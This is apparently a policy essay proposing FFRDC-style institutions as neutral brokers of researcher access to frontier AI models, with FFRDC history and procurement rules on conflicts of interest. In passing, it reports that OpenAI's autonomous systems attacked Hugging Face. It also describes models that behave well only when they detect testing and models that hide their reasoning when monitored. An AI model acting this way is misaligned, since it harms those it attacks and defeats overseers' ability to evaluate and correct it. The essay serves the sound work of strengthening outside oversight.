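# Federally funded research and development centers as a model for neutral AI access brokers

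## What is an FFRDC, and what would an AI access broker do?

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a US government agency sets up and funds over many years, and that an outside body, such as a university or nonprofit corporation, runs under contract. The agency is the center's sponsor and the outside body is its operator. FFRDCs include the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia, a cancer laboratory in Maryland, several observatories, and offices where analysts write studies for the Defense Department.

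*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Gallo, 2026), identifies two features that distinguish a center from an ordinary contractor. First, a center may see government and supplier data, including trade secrets, that it could not see under a normal contract. Second, the relationship is long-term. An agreement runs for up to five years at a time, and the sponsor can renew it after a review. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. In return, the center accepts duties of objectivity and disclosure, and may not use this information to compete with private firms for federal work. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets out these terms.

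Outsiders cannot check much about the most advanced AI models without seeing some of their developers' secrets. An access broker would therefore stand between AI developers and outside researchers and decide who may study a model, how deeply and on what terms. Developers now mostly make those decisions themselves.

### Centers, sponsors and operators

As of February 2026, there were 41 FFRDCs, sponsored by 12 federal agencies, alone or jointly. The Department of Energy sponsored 16 and the Defense Department 10. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses the government's AI testing center, CAISI, sponsored one. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, the centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025. The federal government supplied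 $31.3 billion of that, and businesses supplied $256.7 million, less than one percent of the total.

Twelve centers spent more than $1 billion each and accounted for about four-fifths of total FFRDC spending. Sandia alone spent $4.7 billion. The average FFRDC is therefore a poor guide to what a broker would look like or cost.

The government sorts the centers into three types:

- Research and development laboratories, of which there are 26, invent and prototype new technology. Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Defense Department, is one.
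- Study and analysis centers, of which there are 10, advise on policy and strategy. RAND's Project AIR FORCE does this for the Air Force.
- Systems engineering and integration centers, of which there are 5, help an agency specify, choose and test complicated systems. MITRE's National Security Engineering Center is the Defense Department's example.

RAND and MITRE are nonprofit corporations that each run several FFRDCs for different sponsors and also do other work, so calling either one "an FFRDC", as people often do, is imprecise. A center need not be its own legal entity; criteria that the government issued in 1967 let it be either a separate corporation or a distinct unit inside a larger one. The distinction between a center and its parent organization matters because some rules apply only to the center. For example, Gallo notes that the ban on competing with private firms does not apply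 to the parent organization or its other subsidiaries. The government also need not own the premises. The 1967 criteria asked that most or all of a center's facilities be federally owned or federally funded under the contract, and some operators own the buildings they work in.

### Who decides today

Anyone with an account can query a released AI model, which is a kind of research access, but the developer sets the account's rules. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, noted in a policy brief on the practices of seven major AI companies that a company can restrict a researcher's account and that many companies block the sort of requests a safety researcher needs to make. Deeper access requires the developer's consent, even for the government. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI test their models, but The Next Web reported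 that the companies could withdraw at any time and that no statute required testing before release.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the details had alarmed the field. Six companies then signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). By mid-October, a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work inside Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

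These arrangements give outsiders much more access than they had before. They are also private agreements, in which the company being studied picks the evaluator and negotiates the terms.

### How deep access can go

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks the kinds of access an evaluator might have to a model. At the lowest level, the evaluator has no access before public release. The next levels are black-box, grey-box and white-box access, followed by work inside the company.

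| Access | What the researcher can do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Released product only | Query the model through an ordinary account, with its safeguards on | Little that any customer could not already do |
| Black-box, before release | Query an unreleased model; sometimes read its written reasoning, switch off filters, or use a version without training to refuse | Leaks about dangerous abilities and how to elicit them |
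| Grey-box | See the probability the model gives each possible next word and some of its internal activity; retrain it on chosen data | Clues to the model's size and design; methods for defeating safeguards |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal states; retrain it toward any chosen objective | Reconstruction of parts of the model itself |
| Embedded | Work on site with staff, internal documents, training records and monitoring logs | Exposure of research methods and plans |

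A developer can give researchers white-box access without handing over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone could copy and run. Researchers can send instructions through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's premises.

Deeper access can reveal things that questions and answers alone miss. No one can try every possible prompt, so a dangerous ability may never show up in the sample. With grey-box access, a researcher can retrain the model on a small set of examples and see whether the ability appears, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. White-box methods have uncovered behavior that testers missed when they looked only at inputs and outputs. A model that can tell a test from real use, which is called evaluation awareness, may also behave well only in the test. Apollo Research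 (2026) gave this as a reason outside evaluators now need white-box access.

How much access a researcher needs depends on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, observed that a researcher checking for unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs, while someone estimating what a thief could do with a stolen model may need far more. Whoever decides on access therefore needs the technical judgment to match it to the question.

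The information and time that evaluators get also vary, independently of their access to the model. The information can include what went into the training data, how the company deploys the model, what its own tests found, and which safeguards it uses. A company might give a yes-or-no assurance that its internal results do not contradict an evaluator's, or it might hand over the full reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in a week evaluators can run the tests they already have but can seldom design new ones or rerun those that failed.

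The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies starts with the limits of testing a finished model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's conduct, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns.

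### What evaluators say they lack

The terms of the first embedded assessments are partly public because the evaluators insisted on the right to describe them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account. Over six weeks, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment, which check whether models do what their makers intend. OpenAI approves each staff member. Transluce may ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and may report which requests OpenAI turned down. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

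Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators' complaints should be discounted somewhat, since they have an interest in asking for more access than they get, but the terms are not in dispute and fall short of what Altman promised.

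Even an evaluator with more generous access may be unable to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shares its main conclusions freely but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but readers can't check it, and Anthropic was redacting an assessment of itself.

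Embedding also does little for researchers outside the chosen organizations. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and redactions limited in time and purpose. They added that embedded evaluation should complement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers.

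### The work of a broker

Suppose a university group suspects that a model hides its reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored, and wants to test this on a version the developer has not released. Today the group would write to the developer and might not get a reply. With an access broker, it would apply to the broker instead.

The broker would first check whether applicants are competent to do the study, whether they can keep material secure, and whether they have ties to a rival developer. It would then decide how much access the research question requires. A study of hidden reasoning, for example, might need the model's written reasoning and some of its internal activity, but no training data. Next, the broker would arrange a place to work. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file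 a visitor opens, and on-site rooms for reading documents.

Developers and evaluators each need to keep some information from the other. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators need to protect, above all, the test questions they hold back. A developer that saw those questions could train its model on them, and the test would then measure very little. A broker could keep the questions from the developer and the model's design from the researchers.

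Disputes would arise, mostly over access and redaction. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a disagreement to the company's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so appeals stay within the developer's own organization. A broker that had read the unredacted report could rule on whether a deletion protected a trade secret or public safety, or only spared the company embarrassment. Protecting the right to publish depends largely on that ruling, which should keep private a finding that would help someone build a weapon but allow publication of one that only makes a developer look careless.

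The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already cover these tasks: scoping, secure on-site work, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. A broker would take them over from the developer.

Evaluators who work for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and this risk would be greatest for a broker that dealt with all of them. Unless a law or contract required developers to cooperate, a broker could offer researchers only what the developers had agreed to give. Developers might still agree, because standard terms would save them from negotiating separately with each group and outsiders would have more reason to believe the results.

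### Three meanings of "neutral"

Everyone in this debate wants a neutral party in the middle, but the word covers at least three different things.

Most people take independence to mean independence from the companies under study. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would also rule out other significant business between the two, and any payment that depends on the findings. An organization can meet all of these conditions and still need the company's goodwill, because it depends on the company for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this shaped the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for participants. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR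 A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent at all, citing its staff's social ties to AI company employees and the fact that Anthropic can revoke its access. METR's candor about the November redactions counts against the idea that it is a mouthpiece, but Anthropic can still revoke its access. An FFRDC looks strong on this kind of independence, at least on paper, because nearly all its money comes from sources other than those companies.

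That money comes from the government, though, so it doesn't make a broker independent of the government. Federal agencies buy and use AI systems and may come to regulate them, so they have a stake in what researchers find. A sponsor also reviews its center and decides whether to renew the agreement. A broker might therefore hesitate to admit a researcher whose study could embarrass the sponsor, even without pressure from a developer.

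A broker could be free of both and still have interests of its own. It might want to grow, or hold strong views about how dangerous AI is. It might also run evaluations itself, and so compete with the applicants it vets. Gallo lists similar concerns that Congress has long had about FFRDCs, including competition with the private sector and "mission creep", the spread of a center's work beyond its original purpose. Even if a center did nothing but broker access, the corporation that operates it might take grants and contracts from anyone, including AI developers and the people who fund AI research.

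## Why did the US government create this kind of institution?

The earliest centers came from a hiring problem. When the Second World War began, nearly all American scientists worked in universities and private industry, and the armed forces had no large research staff. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, solved this by paying universities under contract to run laboratories that developed radar and artillery fuses. The Army built the atomic bomb in much the same way. After the war, most of the scientists wanted to return to their own research, but the military and the new Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep some of them.

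*The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) points out that the Commission and the Navy could both have absorbed their wartime laboratories into the government but chose not to, mainly because most of the staff did not want to join the civil service or the military. Universities and companies paid better and gave them more freedom. Dale worked at Sandia, itself an FFRDC, and so had some reason to favor the arrangement, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a study for Congress, gives much the same account.

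The hiring problem explains why the centers stood outside the government, but not why so many of them were nonprofits. The Atomic Energy Commission was willing to use companies. AT&T took on Sandia, and Monsanto and then Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge. According to Dale and Moy, these firms escaped charges of conflict of interest because the law prohibited a commercial nuclear weapons industry, so they had no bombs of their own to sell. The Air Force, by contrast, bought aircraft and missiles from competing manufacturers, and it soon ran into trouble over who employed its advisers.

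### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

In October 1945 the Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force two years later, held a conference on how to set up a permanent group of scientists to study future warfare. The planners doubted that civil service pay and personnel rules would let them assemble such a group inside the government, or that scientists would join a project the military ran directly. They did not think a university would want highly classified work. They also thought the project would start faster if they attached it to an existing firm. In March 1946 they gave Douglas Aircraft a $10 million contract for Project RAND. It helped that a son of the commanding general, Henry "Hap" Arnold, had married Donald Douglas's daughter.

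RAND's task was to recommend "preferred techniques and instrumentalities" for intercontinental warfare. Because RAND was a unit inside Douglas, people on one manufacturer's payroll were advising the Air Force on which weapons it should want and learning a good deal about its plans. RAND also gave subcontracts to Boeing and Northrop, so Douglas's rivals were working for part of Douglas.

Douglas's rivals were suspicious, and Douglas was unhappy too. Its managers believed that the Air Force, anxious to look even-handed, had withheld contracts that Douglas might have won. Dale and Moy add that the Air Force felt Douglas was neglecting RAND and making too much profit from it. Although Douglas seemed to benefit from the arrangement, suspicion alone made it costly for the company, without any proof that Douglas had misused what it knew.

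The parties agreed to separate. RAND became a nonprofit corporation in 1948, with its own board and initial funding from the Ford Foundation, and it had about 300 employees when it took over the Air Force contract that November. The main safeguard was its independence from manufacturers, since it had no shareholders and no aircraft to sell. RAND also chose to go further, and a 1952 Air Force study criticized it for refusing to take part in analysis that could lead to a contract for an industrial firm.

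The Air Force ran into the same difficulty twice more within a decade. In 1957 RAND spun off the division that trained air defense crews and wrote their software. The Air Force rejected an initial proposal to make it a commercial company because of conflicts of interest, so the division became the nonprofit System Development Corporation. That year the Air Force also hired Melpar, a maker of military test equipment, to run an office that assessed new weapons. Other companies and one of the Air Force's own commands protested. RAND suggested using an in-house group of about 200 analysts. The Air Force declined, apparently because it doubted its own staff's objectivity and responsiveness, and in July 1958 it set up another nonprofit, Analytic Services, with RAND's help. The Air Force went outside even though civil servants were available, so difficulty hiring can't have been the whole reason.

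### MITRE takes over from Lincoln Laboratory

MITRE's founding fits the conflict-of-interest explanation less well. It began with SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air defense system that used digital computers to connect radars and control centers with interceptor weapons. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed it at Lincoln Laboratory, which opened in 1951. (Gallo places Lincoln's founding in the Second World War, but MIT's wartime radar center was a predecessor, the Radiation Laboratory, and it had closed.)

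By the late 1950s SAGE was turning from an experiment into a working system. Someone had to oversee the engineering as manufacturers built the parts, but the Air Force lacked the expertise. According to a planning paper from the period, which MITRE (2019) has put online, officials interviewed industrial firms and other organizations that already gave the Air Force technical support, and concluded that the people planning SAGE at Lincoln were the most competent group available.

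The privileged knowledge was held by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had nothing to sell, but MIT regarded putting SAGE into operation as outside the laboratory's scientific mission. A commercial contractor could have hired the team, but the Air Force did not want one to, again because of potential conflicts of interest. MITRE was incorporated as a nonprofit on July 21, 1958, and 485 Lincoln employees moved to it, according to MITRE's own history of SAGE. The main aim in this case was to keep a proven team together, and conflict of interest mattered because it ruled out a commercial contractor, the most obvious new employer.

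MITRE's founders confined it to government work. It took on a second client, the Federal Aviation Administration, in 1959, but it could not work outside the federal government until its board amended its certificate of incorporation in 1968. MITRE's *Our Story* still describes it as a company that does not compete with industry and is therefore well placed to bring government, industry and universities together. An AI access broker would have to make a similar claim.

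### Aerospace and the missile makers' secrets

The Aerospace Corporation is the clearest case of a center created to resolve a conflict of interest. In February 1954 an Air Force committee reported that the United States could develop an intercontinental missile by 1960. According to a declassified paper from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, neither industry nor the Air Force had enough in-house expertise to manage the technical side of such a program. The Air Force turned to Ramo-Wooldridge, an engineering firm whose missile division became the Space Technologies Laboratory.

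The laboratory's engineers oversaw the manufacturers' technical work, and the Air Force gave them access to its plans and the manufacturers' proprietary data. Ramo-Wooldridge accepted a clause that barred it from supplying hardware, but its financial backer, Thompson Products, which made parts for cars and aircraft, had not. When the two companies merged in 1958 to form TRW, the laboratory became a wholly owned subsidiary of a company that meant to compete for defense production contracts. Rival contractors objected because the laboratory's engineers could see their designs and its parent company might bid against them.

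Congressional committees had been looking into the matter since 1957 and had two remedies to choose from. The staff of the House Committee on Government Operations proposed a nonprofit modeled on RAND. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, wanted the Air Force to build up its own technical staff, arguing that only the government should coordinate the missile program. The committee sided with its staff. Dale and Moy regard this as the first time Congress endorsed the role that FFRDCs play, and they think many centers might have had to become government offices if GAO had won.

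TRW would not give up its Space Technologies Laboratory, so the Air Force asked a group of private citizens to organize a new corporation. Aerospace was founded on June 3, 1960, with a board and a contract but no staff. Six months later it employed more than 1,700 people. Three-quarters of them came from the laboratory, which also sold Aerospace its first premises and continued some of the work as a subcontractor. The reform changed who employed the engineers, but most of the expertise and knowledge of the manufacturers' designs stayed with the same people. A broker that recruited from AI developers would have the same problem.

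According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Defense Department centers came to accept terms under which they would make no profit, manufacture no products, take no commercial clients and not compete for federal work. The Air Force also insisted that if Aerospace ever closed, its remaining assets should go to the government. RAND's charter instead let the Ford Foundation decide who would get RAND's assets if it closed.

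The Air Force put clauses in its contracts with manufacturers that entitled Aerospace to enter their facilities, talk to their staff and see their information. The Air Force could demand this because it was buying the missiles. The manufacturers did not have to trust Aerospace before they let it in, although the clauses must have been easier to accept because Aerospace had no parent company competing with them. A broker that depended on AI developers' consent would lack the Air Force's leverage.

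### From practice to rule

The number of research centers of this general kind grew from 23 in 1950 to 66 in 1962. No common policy governed them, and each agency settled matters such as ownership and publication case by case. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked the budget director, David Bell, to work with the heads of the main agencies that paid for contract research on a review of the whole practice. The result was the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report.

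Bell's group supported the system. It thought nonprofits, "if strongly led", could be independent of both the government and the commercial market, which made them useful for objective advice. But the group insisted that full-time officials must decide what research to do, who should do it and at what cost. It warned that the Defense Department had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors take over these decisions. Officials also needed enough technical knowledge of their own to judge the advice they received.

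Bell's group then described what we now call an organizational conflict of interest, in which a firm advises the government on a weapon and later seeks a contract to build it or supply a major part. By 1962 most officials accepted that an adviser should not do this. The group added that nonprofit status did not solve the problem, because the managers of a nonprofit also have a strong interest in its survival and success. The group worried about trustees who sat on the boards of several organizations doing government research, and it asked each agency to write a code of conduct.

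The group offered only tentative views on how many clients a center should have, and its answer depended on the kind of work. It thought organizations like RAND should be free to work for a variety of clients, because they were valuable for their detachment, which close control by one agency might damage. It saw organizations like Aerospace as valuable, at least for the time being, as the agents of a single client. An access broker would need RAND's detachment in its judgments, but its daily work of handling companies' secrets under agreed terms would look more like Aerospace's.

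The next step did little about conflicts of interest. On November 1, 1967, the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated science policy across the agencies, sent them a memorandum that renamed Federal Contract Research Centers as FFRDCs. Under the criteria that Gallo lists, a center had to do or manage research under federal direction, get at least 70 percent of its money from the government, usually from one agency, have an average budget of at least $500,000 a year, and have a relationship with its sponsor of about five years or more. Gallo's list contains no rule on conflicts of interest. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the definition was more an attempt to describe existing centers than to set rules for them, and it missed some of them while fitting other organizations that nobody counted as FFRDCs. The government's auditors were still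 asking for clearer terms two years later, in GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969).

In April 1984, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, issued a policy letter that set government-wide rules on conflicts of interest. A center could have privileged access only if it made disclosures to its sponsor and was free of organizational conflicts of interest. It could not compete with private firms in responding to federal requests for proposals, and it could work for others only as far as its sponsor allowed. Before creating a center, the sponsor had to establish that no existing source could meet the need, publish notice of its plans and define the center's mission. Afterward, it had to provide reasonably steady support.

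In 1990 the government wrote these principles into section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The regulation now required a center to work "with objectivity and independence" and called for "a quick response capability", which the Office of Technology Assessment thought may have been a new official purpose. The two aims can conflict. For example, the Air Force had put RAND in California partly to keep officers from interrupting it with everyday requests.

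The rules came more than three decades after RAND left Douglas. By then the government had tried manufacturers, universities and nonprofits as operators, and it had fixed the worst conflicts one at a time.

### A way around pay limits and competition?

Many people in Washington saw the centers as a way around civil service pay limits. In June 1961 the House Appropriations Committee called the use of nonprofit contractors, to a considerable extent, "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". The committee judged Aerospace's salaries excessive, its overhead too high and its planned staff too large, and cut its funding.

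The Office of Technology Assessment describes higher pay than the civil service as an intentional feature of the centers from the outset. In 1957 and 1958, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit center, supplied much of the first staff of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its employees did the same jobs as the agency's civil servants but earned more.

Companies complained about competition from the centers. In the *Congressional Record* of June 1960, critics described the centers as subsidized, untaxed, nationalized industry that took work from private firms. At a House hearing the next year, critics also accused systems engineering organizations of poaching scarce scientists. The main union of federal employees objected too, but because it wanted the government to do more of the work itself.

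Defenders of Aerospace responded partly by citing urgency. One witness told the House Appropriations Committee that under the existing rules the government could not have set up such an organization internally in the time available. That was a fair defense of acting quickly in 1960, but a weak one for a permanent institution. By then, as Dale and Moy acknowledge, industry's technical capabilities rivaled those of the Space Technologies Laboratory, which also weakened the claim that industry lacked the skill. The better answer to the companies was an argument TRW's rivals had made themselves, that a capable firm that also sold hardware could not comfortably inspect its competitors' designs.

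Bell's group accepted much of the criticism about pay. It wrote that the government had been able to contract work out instead of fixing the deficiencies in its own operations, and that the competence of federal laboratories had suffered. It recommended raising federal salaries. It also recommended that, where competition did not hold down a contractor's costs, the government reimburse salaries only up to what similar private jobs paid, and that a senior official personally approve any salary above about $25,000. Kennedy (1962) sent the report to Congress and asked it to reform federal pay that session.

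The group also suggested a "government institute" with its own board, its own merit system and salaries comparable to private ones. The institute would have dealt with the hiring problem without a contractor and had no products to sell, but a cabinet officer or agency head would still have supervised it. The group called the idea promising and recommended further study. Congress kept the centers but limited their growth in 1964 by capping the Defense Department's total spending on them.

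## What do the rules require, and where do they stop?

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers how every FFRDC is created, used, reviewed and closed. The ten defense centers must also follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (Instruction 5000.77, 2018) and the limits that Congress sets each year when it funds the department.

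Section 35.017 now exists in two versions because the government is rewriting the whole regulation. The codified version, *Part 35* (2026), still had the old numbering in March 2026. The rewritten version, published online as *FAR Overhaul*, moves the FFRDC rules to a new subpart, as sections 35.401 to 35.409. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk*, a law firm's marked-up comparison, shows where each old section went. The drafters kept every section but changed some important wording, mostly on competition.

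The executive order behind the rewriting aimed to keep only provisions that a statute requires or that are "essential to sound procurement". Most of the FFRDC rules began as White House policy and not as statute, so the drafters presumably judged them essential. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, defense contracting officers have used the new text in place of the codified one since February 1, 2026. (The Department of War is a second name that the Defense Department now uses.)

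Other agencies can adopt the new text in the same way while the government turns it into a final rule. The first proposed rules came out in June, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Part 35 followed in September, in the batch covered by the firm's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported that the public had 31 days to comment. The work was still going on in October, when Federal News Network's *In 'unusual arrangement,' Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) confirmed that Kevin Rhodes would stay on in a limited role to help put the overhaul in place.

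### What a center is for and what it may see

A center must meet a "special long-term research or development need" that the government's own staff and existing contractors cannot meet as effectively. A sponsor therefore does not have to show that nobody else could do the work. Later work must fall within the center's purpose, mission, general scope of effort or special competency. Any one of these is enough, so a center with broad skills can take on a good deal of work that its founders never planned.

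A center's special access covers government employees, equipment and premises as well as data. But the section doesn't require suppliers to open their files. The government has to secure that access in its contracts, as the Air Force did for Aerospace. Under Department of Defense rules, sponsors are to write access provisions into each center's contract, and the office that commissions a project is to help the center get the data. Congress also authorized a pilot program, due to expire in December 2020, that gave participating centers access to sensitive information on set conditions, which suggests that the general rule had not worked smoothly.

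The requirement to be free from organizational conflicts of interest is the most strictly worded of the duties that come with this access. An ordinary contractor can often keep a contract by managing a conflict, but a center is supposed to have none.

The duties of independence and disclosure are weaker than they appear. The section does not define independence or specify whom a center should be independent of. The center has to disclose its affairs only to the sponsor, so a supplier whose designs the center holds has no right under the section to learn about the center's other ties. The conditions for a new center also require it to disclose its affairs "(as an FFRDC)", which may not cover the operator's other business.

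### The sponsoring agreement and the review

The sponsor and the center must sign a sponsoring agreement when the center begins. It can be part of a contract or a separate document, but the sponsor has to label it clearly. The agreement, or the sponsor's general policies, must at a minimum cover:

- the center's purpose and mission;
- how the two sides would end the relationship, including who would own the assets and pay the debts;
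- what happens to any money the center has saved;
- a ban on competing for federal work;
- whether the center may work for anyone other than the sponsor, and if so for whom and by what procedure.

These terms give the sponsor a lot of discretion. Under the codified text, an agreement may allow work for profit-making companies. The rewritten text drops companies from its list of examples, though its definition of a "nonsponsor" still includes organizations outside the government. Under either version, a sponsor can refuse all outside work. If it allows some, the center may take on only work that is not otherwise available from the private sector.

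Before each renewal, the sponsor must comprehensively review whether the need for the center still exists, whether someone else could now meet it, how well the center has served the sponsor, whether its managers control costs, and whether it still satisfies the conditions for setting up a center. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew. If the agency no longer wants the center, it must give other agencies that use it a chance to take over the sponsorship. If none does, the government phases the center out.

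The review must also assess the center's ability to stay objective and independent. The sponsor conducts the review, so it judges, among other things, whether the center has been independent of the sponsor. The section does not require an outside reviewer or publication of the results.

Defense reviews have to be more detailed. The sponsor must document the alternatives it considered and why it rejected each one, and record any criticism from the offices that used the center. The Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering approves the result. The review can also recommend keeping the center but holding a competition to choose its operator.

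### The non-compete rule and its gap

The codified section has two provisions on competition, and both are narrower than the common summary of the non-compete rule, "FFRDCs can't compete with industry".

The first is a policy statement that it is "not the Government's intent" for a center to use privileged information or facilities to compete with the private sector. Under the rewritten text, centers "must not" do so. The new wording is firmer, but it still covers only competition that draws on the center's special access.

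The second provision, which goes into the sponsoring agreement, forbids the center to compete with any organization that is not an FFRDC "in response to a Federal agency request for proposal", the document in which an agency invites bids. The ban does not cover bids to operate an FFRDC or work for private customers, although a sponsor can forbid private work separately. A center may also answer an agency that is only asking what it can do. The rewritten version refers to competing "for Federal contracts", which on its face also covers contracts awarded without a formal request for proposal.

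Under the next sentence of the codified text, the ban "is not required to be applied" to the center's parent organization, or to the parent's other subsidiaries, in their work outside the center. A nonprofit corporation can therefore run a center that never bids for federal contracts while another of its divisions does. The codified wording at least indicates that sponsors may extend the ban to the parent. In the rewritten text, the restriction "does not apply" to the parent. A sponsor could presumably still add a stricter term, because the agreement's required terms are only a minimum.

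This exemption is sensible, since without it MIT's academic departments might have to stop competing for federal research contracts because of Lincoln Laboratory's work. But it applies just as broadly to a corporation whose centers are most of its business, even though the same president and board may oversee both the center and the division that bids.

Three defense centers (Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing) also have their own exemption under a 1994 law, which lets them respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. These centers work mainly as laboratories, so competing for research money is closer to their usual work than it would be for a center that advises on purchases.

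### Three kinds of conflict

The non-compete rule covers only bidding. The duty to be free from organizational conflicts of interest is much broader, but section 35.017 does not define the term. Its meaning comes from the regulation's general rules for contractors, in subpart 9.5, and from decisions on disputed contracts.

Lawyers usually divide these conflicts into three kinds, which Subpart 9.5 implies but does not name. According to *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the division first appeared in a 1995 decision by GAO, which also hears complaints from losing bidders.

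**Unequal access to information** arises when a company learns something through one government contract that helps it win another. Suppose a firm that processes the Army's truck maintenance records sees what each manufacturer charges for parts. If it later bids to supply those parts, it will know its rivals' prices without their knowing its own.

**Impaired objectivity** arises when a company has to judge something in which it has a stake. For example, a firm that inspects bridges for the government has a reason to find cracks if it also owns the company that repairs them, or to overlook cracks if its subsidiary built the bridge.

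**Biased ground rules** arise when a company helps write the terms of a competition that it or an affiliate then enters. For example, it might specify a battery that only its factory makes. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers tend to specify what they know.

Unequal access and impaired objectivity need different remedies, which matters for a center inside a larger organization. A firewall can deal with unequal access by keeping the people who have seen the information away from the people writing the bid. It does much less for impaired objectivity, because an adviser who never speaks to the sales division may still know that the employer profits from one answer. The usual remedies for impaired objectivity are to give up one of the two conflicting jobs or hand the evaluation to someone else.

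A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) would add the three kinds of conflict to the regulation's formal definition and move the conflict rules from subpart 9.5 to Part 3, which already covers employees' personal conflicts. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, the definition would cover an entity "or its affiliate(s)" and count relationships with private and foreign organizations. That would help with the gap in the non-compete rule, under which a center's parent may be free to bid even though its interests can still give the center a conflict. The proposal would only cover conflicts created by an actual relationship or activity, so the mere possibility that a contractor might act in bad faith would not count.

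### What the Defense Department adds

Instruction 5000.77 restricts the parent organizations of defense centers, which the government-wide section leaves optional. The parent may do outside work for public bodies and nonprofits, but may not "normally" work for profit-making companies. If the sponsor makes an exception, the work must not be exclusive to one company and must benefit the center's mission. No outside work may compete with the center's own work, distract from it, or create the appearance of a conflict. The parent also may not win work by using information it has only because it runs the center.

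The center itself may not do commercial work. The instruction defines this broadly, to include work on behalf of a company that adds to the company's profit or competitive advantage. Any work for another federal agency needs the sponsor's advance approval and must not impair the center's work for the Department of Defense. Because these limits reduce the operator's income, the department accepts them as a reason to consider paying it a fee on top of its costs.

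Universities get much easier terms. A university that runs a defense center may work for companies and, to protect academic freedom, does not have to disclose its activities outside the center. The department may terminate the center if those activities conflict with its public purpose. Termination is drastic, however, and the department would first have to find out about activities that the university had no duty to report.

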